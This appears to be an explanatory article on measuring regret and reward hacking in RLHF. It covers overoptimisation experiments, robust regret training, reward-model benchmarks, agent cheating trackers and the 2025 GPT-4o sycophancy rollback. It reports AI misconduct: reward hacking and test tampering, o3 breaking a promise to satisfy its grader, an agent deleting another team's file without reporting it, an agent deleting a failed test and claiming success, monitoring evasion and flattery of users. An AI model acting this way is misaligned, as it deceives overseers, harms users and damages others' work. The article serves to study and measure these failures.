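A developer can't compute a policy's regret without the true reward, but an experimenter can choose the true reward in advance. The experimenter hides it from the learner, trains a policy on an imperfect substitute, and then scores the policy with the true reward. In a small simulated environment, the true reward can be a table of numbers. For language models, researchers usually use a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's judgements, and then train the policy on the proxy.

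Most of these experiments report the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. They still don't report regret against the best policy, because nobody can search every possible response for the one with the highest gold reward. If the gain peaks during a run and then shrinks, the drop from the peak to the end is the regret against the policy that stopping at the peak would have produced. Regret against the best policy is at least that large.

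### Gold reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the founding study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold model. They generated 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, kept a tenth of them for testing, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

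As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They found that the gold score is fitted well by simple functions of the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, with two constants fitted separately for each method and proxy.

| Method | Gain in gold reward | Peak at | Back to the starting level at |
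|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | d(a − b·d) | d = a/(2b) | d = a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b·log d) | d = e^(a/b − 1) | d = e^(a/b) |

The constant a sets how fast the gold reward improves at first, and b sets how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that improvement. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N. The gain then peaks at 1.25 standard deviations of gold reward, with about 1,400 samples per prompt. With 60,000 samples it falls to 1.16, so using more than 40 times as much computation makes the responses slightly worse.

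Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, before running the experiment up to N = 60,000, so the curve successfully predicted the later results. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite there.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy faster.

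Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, so KL divergence is a poor unit for comparing the two. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy reached at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

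Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors choosing responses with higher scores always keeps helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

A natural remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Suppose a run covers distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and a and b stay the same. Summing the reinforcement learning curve over the rounds gives a total gain of d(a − b·log d + b·log k), which is b·d·log k more than a single round over the same distance. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve but did not test it.

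### Other methods and more data

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve used for reinforcement learning to methods that train directly on comparisons, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact formula probably doesn't deserve much weight.

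The gold score can also fall while the proxy score rises when a language model marks responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In one medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Mild optimisation may never reach the point where gold reward starts to fall. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports no fall under best-of-N with up to 256 samples, which is a KL divergence of at most about 4.5, and looks for one under reinforcement learning instead.

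How far one can safely optimise should depend on how much feedback the proxy has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ:

Gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response suits the current prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data carry no information about the rest. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log m), so even perfect use of the data can't gain more than about this amount with m = 2pM. A KL divergence of K allows a policy to pick roughly the best of e^K responses. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of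 M, since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold gain and a line in log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. A line in √M explained only 80% and a line in M only 57%, so returns to data clearly diminish fast. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, it would take a trillion comparisons to double the gain from 1,000. The experiment used a gold model and either best-of-N or reweighted samples from the reference policy, so it is still unknown whether the rule holds for human preferences or trained policies.

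### The gold model is a proxy too

These experiments measure the gap between one model's scores and another's. Gao and colleagues say their design leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually intend. People may prefer a response that only appears to do what they want, as when a robot hand learned to look as though it were grasping a ball. A gold model that imitates those people would also give that response a high score.

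The problem is worst when the gold model and the proxy share a fault. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a language model's score as the sum of true quality, noise, and a bias towards features such as length or flattery. If both models have the same bias, subtracting one score from the other cancels it. A policy that learned to flatter would seem to improve by both measures, and the experiment would show no loss.

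A measured fall in the gold score can also overstate the real fall in quality. Strong optimisation produces odd responses that may be unlike any in the gold model's training data, so the gold model may score them too low.

Researchers try to limit this by using several judges. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* averages two gold models and checks the results against a separate judge. Even so, the gold model built on Qwen favoured Qwen's responses by about 0.05 standard deviations relative to the other gold model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a criterion as met only if models from three companies agree, and calls this panel a "stronger reference, not ground truth". The panel's members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, so the panel is a good stand-in for ordinary grading, but it can't reveal mistakes that people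 and models both make.

### Small environments with exact rewards

In a small enough environment, the experimenter can specify the true reward directly instead of relying on a gold model. Karwowski and colleagues sampled grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. In each, they drew a true reward and a second, unrelated reward, and took a series of proxies along the line between the two. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength and recorded the policy's value under the true reward.

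In 19.3% of 30,400 sampled cases, the true value was lower at full optimisation than at its highest point along the way. The figure includes falls of any size and depends on the mix of environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often real training runs go wrong. The experiments used no language models or neural networks, so the fall can happen without them.

A policy can end with regret even if its expected true reward never falls during optimisation. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 10, 8 and 0, and proxy rewards of 0, 6 and 0. The policy starts with equal probabilities, and optimising the proxy moves probability evenly from A and C to B. The expected true reward rises steadily from 6 to 8, but this is still 2 below the 10 that A would earn, so the final regret is 2.

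Sampling cases also doesn't establish the worst case. A worst-case bound has to allow for a proxy whose single error falls on the most harmful response, and random draws will almost never put it there. The correlations between STARC distances and regret have the same limitation, because they also come from randomly drawn rewards. An experiment can refute a claimed bound with one counterexample, or suggest that typical losses are far below it, but only a proof can show that the bound holds in every case.

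### Training against worst-case regret

Experiments with a known reward can also compare decision rules. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a language model to minimise worst-case regret over rewards near the learned one. Their objective is

minimise over π: max over P in U_δ of [ max over π_c of J_P(π_c) − J_P(π) ]

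P is a distribution over reward functions, since users may differ, and J_P is a policy's average value under P. The comparator π_c is the policy that would be best if P were known. The set U_δ contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned reward, which roughly means every distribution that can be reached by changing the learned rewards by at most δ on average. A policy's value depends only on the average reward of each response, so for a single prompt the set reduces to all lists of rewards whose absolute differences from the learned scores add up to at most δ.

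Wang and colleagues call this distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO). The standard alternative, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), maximises the lowest value over the same set. DRRO and DRO apply minimax regret and maximin value, respectively, to a set of candidate rewards, which ordinary RLHF lacks.

For a fixed policy that returns response i with probability πᵢ, the worst-case regret has a simple formula:

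Worst-case regret = δ + maxᵢ (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢ r̂ᵢ

To see why, suppose the comparator always returns response i. Raising that response's reward by δ adds δ to the comparator's value but only δπᵢ to the policy's, so the gap grows by δ(1 − πᵢ). Lowering the reward of another response j by δ widens the gap by δπⱼ, which is never larger because πᵢ and πⱼ add up to at most one. In the worst case, the whole change can therefore fall on one response, usually one with a high score that the policy seldom returns.

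Suppose responses A, B and C have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ = 1. Cutting the reward of the response the policy returns most often gives the lowest value.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Worst-case regret | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.07 | 0.27 |

Minimax regret gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which makes r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ equal to 0.4 for both A and B. The formula then gives 1 + 0.4 − 0.92 = 0.48. Maximin gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It uses the scores to exclude C, but swapping the scores of A and B would not change its result. If A's score rose to 1.5, minimax regret would return A 85% of the time, and maximin would still return A and B equally often.

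Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, DRRO's policy is at least as good as DRO's under the true reward. This guarantee has limited value, because when the ranking is correct, always returning the top response has no regret and neither form of caution is needed. If the learned reward ranks A and B in the wrong order, and their true rewards are 0.8 and 1, DRO does slightly better, with an average true reward of 0.90 against DRRO's 0.88.

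A bigger weakness is that the set of candidate rewards ignores how much data supports each score. Suppose the useless response has a learned reward of 1.1 and a true reward of 0, and 20 good responses have true and learned rewards of 1. With δ = 1.1, the set includes the true reward, but minimax regret still returns the useless response every time. That choice has a worst-case regret of 1.0, compared with 1.2 for spreading evenly over the good responses. With so many near-equal options, no response can get much probability, so hedging helps very little. Maximin spreads over all 21 responses and returns the useless one less than 5% of the time. Whether it is better to be cautious about regret or reward therefore depends on where the errors are.

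Other work on robust RLHF is mostly cautious about value. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single learned score with a distribution of possible scores r and train on

effective reward = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If two reward models give a response scores of 1 and 0, its effective reward is 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 0.1. A very large β gives the average of the scores, and a β near zero gives the lowest. Several existing ways of combining reward models turn out to be limits or approximations of this formula.

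### How the regret method performed

A language model can give far too many responses to list, so DRRO works from samples. It draws 16 responses to each prompt and adds a bonus to the proxy reward. The bonus is larger for responses that combine a high score with a low probability. The best version shares the bonus among the samples and increases δ as the policy moves away from its starting point. The rest of the procedure is GRPO, a common algorithm that reinforces responses scoring above the average of their group.

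Wang and colleagues measured the gain in gold reward on held-out prompts. The table shows this gain at each method's best point, averaged over five runs, along with the proxy's gain at the same point.

| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain at that point |
|---|---|---|
| DRRO, shared bonus and growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| DRRO, bonus to one sample | 1.17 | 2.42 |
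| Average of five reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

DRO did worse than using no robust method at all, which is decent evidence that optimizing worst-case value was too cautious here. The case for DRRO over GRPO is weaker. The simpler version of DRRO lost to both GRPO and PPO, so the advantage depends on refinements whose settings Wang and colleagues tuned using the gold model. The DRO run had a fixed δ. Identifying the peaks also requires the gold model, so a developer without one wouldn't know when to stop training.

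The policy was tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters, and no human judged its responses, which were at most 128 tokens long. The proxy was trained on 20,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model and agreed with it on 85.7% of test pairs. When Wang and colleagues switched to a proxy with 95.2% agreement, the methods' results became more similar, as one would expect when the proxy has little error to guard against.

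The experiment also provides little evidence about worst-case regret, the quantity that DRRO minimises. It used one gold model, and therefore one true reward, and the results are averages under that reward. Testing the guarantee would require trying many rewards from the set, including the most damaging ones. Five runs are very few even for assessing ordinary bad luck in training, since five good runs out of five are statistically compatible with a rate of bad outcomes as high as 45%.

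### Equal regret, different aims

A policy can also have low regret for the wrong reason. One model might do what its developers intend, while another does whatever it predicts the grader, the automated process that scores it, will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two models act identically and have the same regret, possibly zero. They act differently only when the grader rewards something the developers did not intend.

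Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such conflicts artificially. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals about what graders reward and what users or OpenAI's leadership prefer. For one copy, the documents had the grader favouring some behaviour and the other party opposing it. For a second copy, they had the reverse. The measure is

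(rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it) − (rate when the grader opposes it)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference over users'. The documents have to state both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might reasonably infer that users shared it.

Many of the tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, though the trend was clear on some sets and mixed on others. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, the gaps changed comparatively little.

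Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
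| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Suppose the true reward is 1 for keeping the promise and 0 for breaking it. After documents in which the grader rewards honesty, the late version has a regret of 0.09 and the early one 0.24, so a developer who tested only that condition would pick the late version as the more honest. After the opposite documents, the late version has a regret of 0.87 and the early one 0.40. Regret can distinguish the two kinds of model only if the test includes situations where the grader and the developers disagree.

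To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to favour the grader, users or leadership, then tested whether it could recover those preferences. It mostly did, although the model trained to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar version of Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

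The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone. Højmark and colleagues had to rework the documents and training many times before the results were reliable. If the same method found no gap in a new model, the model might be indifferent to its grader, or the documents might not have worked.

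## Measuring deployed systems, where the true reward is unknown

Nobody can calculate a released model's regret, because nobody observes the true reward or knows what the best policy would have done.

The unknown best policy is the smaller problem. If two policies have the same comparator, then

Regret(π₁) − Regret(π₂) = J(π₂) − J(π₁)

because the comparator's value cancels. A developer choosing between two finished models therefore needs only the difference in their values. But that difference still depends on the true reward, and it can't show whether both models are nearly as good as possible or both far from it.

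Developers and outside testers rely on substitutes, which differ in what they put in place of the true reward and the comparator.

| Measure | Stand-in for the true reward | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy | Correct answers in a test set | None, since it tests the reward model and not the policy |
| Judged comparisons | A judge's preference | A rival model or a human professional |
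| Rate of bad behaviour | A definition of misconduct | A policy that never misbehaves |
| User feedback | Ratings and usage | Usually the previous version |

### Reward-model accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test prompts on which a reward model gives the right response the highest score. It approximates the error in the learned reward, which is a cause of regret, but does not measure how optimisation changes the effect of that error.

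*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind with 1,865 prompts, and researchers still use it, for instance in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Most prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Other prompts have many right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The best reward model in the 2025 paper scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

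Malik and colleagues tested whether these scores predict task performance by having 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark score and average task score was 0.87. This is a strong correlation, but best-of-16 is a mild form of optimisation. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most about 1.8, which leaves few chances for a reward model's errors to do serious harm.

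Accuracy was a much weaker predictor of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a policy that started with an average task score of 54.1. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, which roughly matched the 60.3 that Direct Preference Optimization achieved. Some of the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all, because they came from a different line of language models than the policy. They therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so their figures don't show how much a policy's score would have fallen if training had continued.

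A benchmark can also become less useful as reward models improve. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared the accuracy of reward models with the regret of the resulting policies, using a stand-in for the true reward. They optimised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against different reward models. More accurate reward models generally led to less regret, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies with quite different regret. The relationship was stronger for best-of-N than for PPO, which they had expected because best-of-N is more stable and makes more local changes.

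The link is weak partly because accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy usually produces, the true reward rises very slowly in training, however accurate the ranking is.

Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 10, 8 and 0, and a simple policy with one adjustable parameter per response starts by returning each a third of the time. One reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. Another wrongly puts B first, with scores of 0.8, 1 and 0. After one small step of gradient ascent, the gain in true reward is 26 times as large with the second model. Full optimisation would give a higher true reward with the first model, because it leads to A rather than B, but a developer with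 a limited training budget might stop before then. The coverage bound assumes full optimisation, so it excludes this kind of loss.

Multiplying the first model's scores by 26 would close the gap in this example, and some training algorithms rescale scores automatically. Rescaling can't help as much when a reward model barely distinguishes between a particular policy's responses. The same reward model may distinguish well between another policy's responses, so Razin and colleagues conclude that the best reward model depends on the policy it will train, which no single accuracy score can reflect.

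### Judged comparisons

Asking judges to compare responses tests the policy directly. However, the theorems about win rate define it using the true reward, while real judges, whether people or language models, also react to features that users may not value.

Length is the best-known example. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A model that learned nothing except to write more would then beat its earlier version in 60% of comparisons. Some benchmarks, such as AlpacaEval 2, correct for this, but the correction can go too far when longer answers are better because they contain more.

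Other biases come from style, the order of the responses, and a model judge's preference for text from its own model family. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether style misleads reward models. *Beyond Rubrics* shuffles the responses before a model judges them, so that a preference for the first position can't consistently help the right answer. These precautions only work against biases that are already known.

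A win rate also depends on the model it is measured against. The same policy might win 60% of comparisons against last year's model and 40% against this year's. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, avoids this by using human work as the standard. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's.

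The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began. A year later, top models from OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded on about 20%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Because the professionals' work doesn't change, these figures show real progress, which win rates against changing rivals can't.

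The professional is the comparator for regret here. A score of 41.3% means the agent fell short on 58.7% of projects, but it doesn't show by how much, because an empty file and an animation with one clumsy scene each count as one failure. Even a score of 100% wouldn't imply zero regret against the best possible policy. The score also depends on the judges noticing faults. Mantas Mazeika, who helped create the index, told IT Brew that an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. A judge who looked only at the picture could count that as a success.

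### How often agents cheat

Another approach is to choose behaviour that would be bad under almost any plausible true reward, and count how often it happens. For example, the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (Gray Swan, 2026) tests 20 models in 25 scenarios. Its results include the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
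| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

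Faisal also reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1% like Fable 5.2, has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between the best models therefore mean little, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, under a published policy on conflicts of interest.

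The rates depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Adding 25 scenarios with no opportunity to cheat would halve every model's rate. According to IT Brew, Claude Opus 5.5's rate on CheatBench, a similar benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, is 11%, almost three times Gray Swan's figure.

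Even small changes to a scenario can affect how often a model misbehaves. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a test in which a safe method keeps failing while a harmful shortcut works. OpenAI's o3 took the shortcut 2.2% of the time without pressure and 10.5% under the greatest pressure. Also giving the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name raised the rate to 40.3%, although the model still had information about the tool's consequences. Each figure describes o3's behaviour in a particular situation, so none is its "real" rate of misbehaviour.

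Real use gives a more relevant mix of situations. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe overstatements of success, and about 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete.

All such figures also depend on detection. NIST, the US standards agency, searched old test transcripts for cheating and warns that its figures show what its tool detected, not an absolute rate for any model. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning, so a monitor that looked only for such rationales would miss more than a quarter of episodes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*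 (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses them. This makes the counts more trustworthy, but only for the planted loopholes.

### From a rate to a loss

Even a perfectly measured rate is only one part of the expected loss from cheating:

Expected loss = Σ (frequency of situation k) × (rate of cheating in k) × (harm from cheating in k)

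A cheating benchmark estimates the middle factor for the situations it includes. Gray Swan's average gives all 25 scenarios equal weight, regardless of how often users encounter them or how much harm would follow.

A cheating rate that ignores severity can rank agents in the opposite order from their average loss. Suppose half of a benchmark's scenarios offer a trivial shortcut with a loss of 1, and half offer a dangerous one with a loss of 1,000. An agent that takes 8% of the trivial shortcuts and none of the dangerous ones has a cheating rate of 4% and an average loss of 0.04. An agent that takes 2% of the dangerous shortcuts and none of the trivial ones has a cheating rate of 1% but an average loss of 10.

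Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of them, minor in 38.1%, significant in 17.1% and severe in 3.4%, with the rest unrated. If these four levels are weighted 0, 1, 10 and 100, the severe cases account for 62% of the total loss. If they are weighted 0, 1, 2 and 3, the severe cases account for 12%. So even with severity labels, the total loss depends on weights that nobody has measured. The reports are also unverified complaints, and nobody can calculate a rate of misbehavior from them without knowing how many sessions went well.

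How often an agent has the opportunity to cheat also matters. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that the target cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents have such opportunities many times a day. If an agent had 100 opportunities a day and an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each, it would cheat at least once on 55% of days.

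Other losses don't appear in a cheating rate. An agent that gave up on every task would never cheat, but its regret would be large. A model can also do well on one hazard and badly on another. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports, from the same tracker, that attacks hiding malicious instructions in outside content succeeded 2.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Combining these results into one ranking would require weights for the different harms, and those weights are a large part of what the true reward would supply.

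Cheating can also inflate measures of a model's capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may seem able to complete a hard task when it has only exploited the test. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, three OpenAI models each cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of their 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Counting those runs as successes overestimates the policy's value and so underestimates its regret.

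### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because its responses were too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update got through testing.

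The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0, while user ratings average 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the main signal has 30% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight drops to 20%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A developer could reduce the weight in several steps and see no change in the preferred answer until the last one.

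Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users who tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that tracked sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' response.

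The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By late Sunday OpenAI was changing the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said that launching was "the wrong call".

The A/B tests suggested that the update had negative regret relative to the previous version, but OpenAI's later judgement implies that the regret was positive. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't have fixed this, because the tests relied partly on the kind of feedback that the training had just begun to reward. A bias towards agreeable answers could therefore raise both the training reward and the test results. Gold-model experiments have the same weakness when the gold model and the proxy share a fault.

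The timing of the feedback made the problem worse. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If a chatbot encourages someone to make a rash decision, they may rate the response highly and regret the decision a month later. A rating collected straight after the response can't include that loss.

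Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early trial for users who opt in to give feedback. Outside testers now measure sycophancy too, and Gray Swan's tracker includes a benchmark for it.

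These changes seem sensible, but one failure is weak evidence about how much to trust testers' unease. To judge that, OpenAI would need to know how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A developer who blocked every update that felt slightly off would also incur regret by withholding improvements from users, and no post-mortem would reveal that regret.
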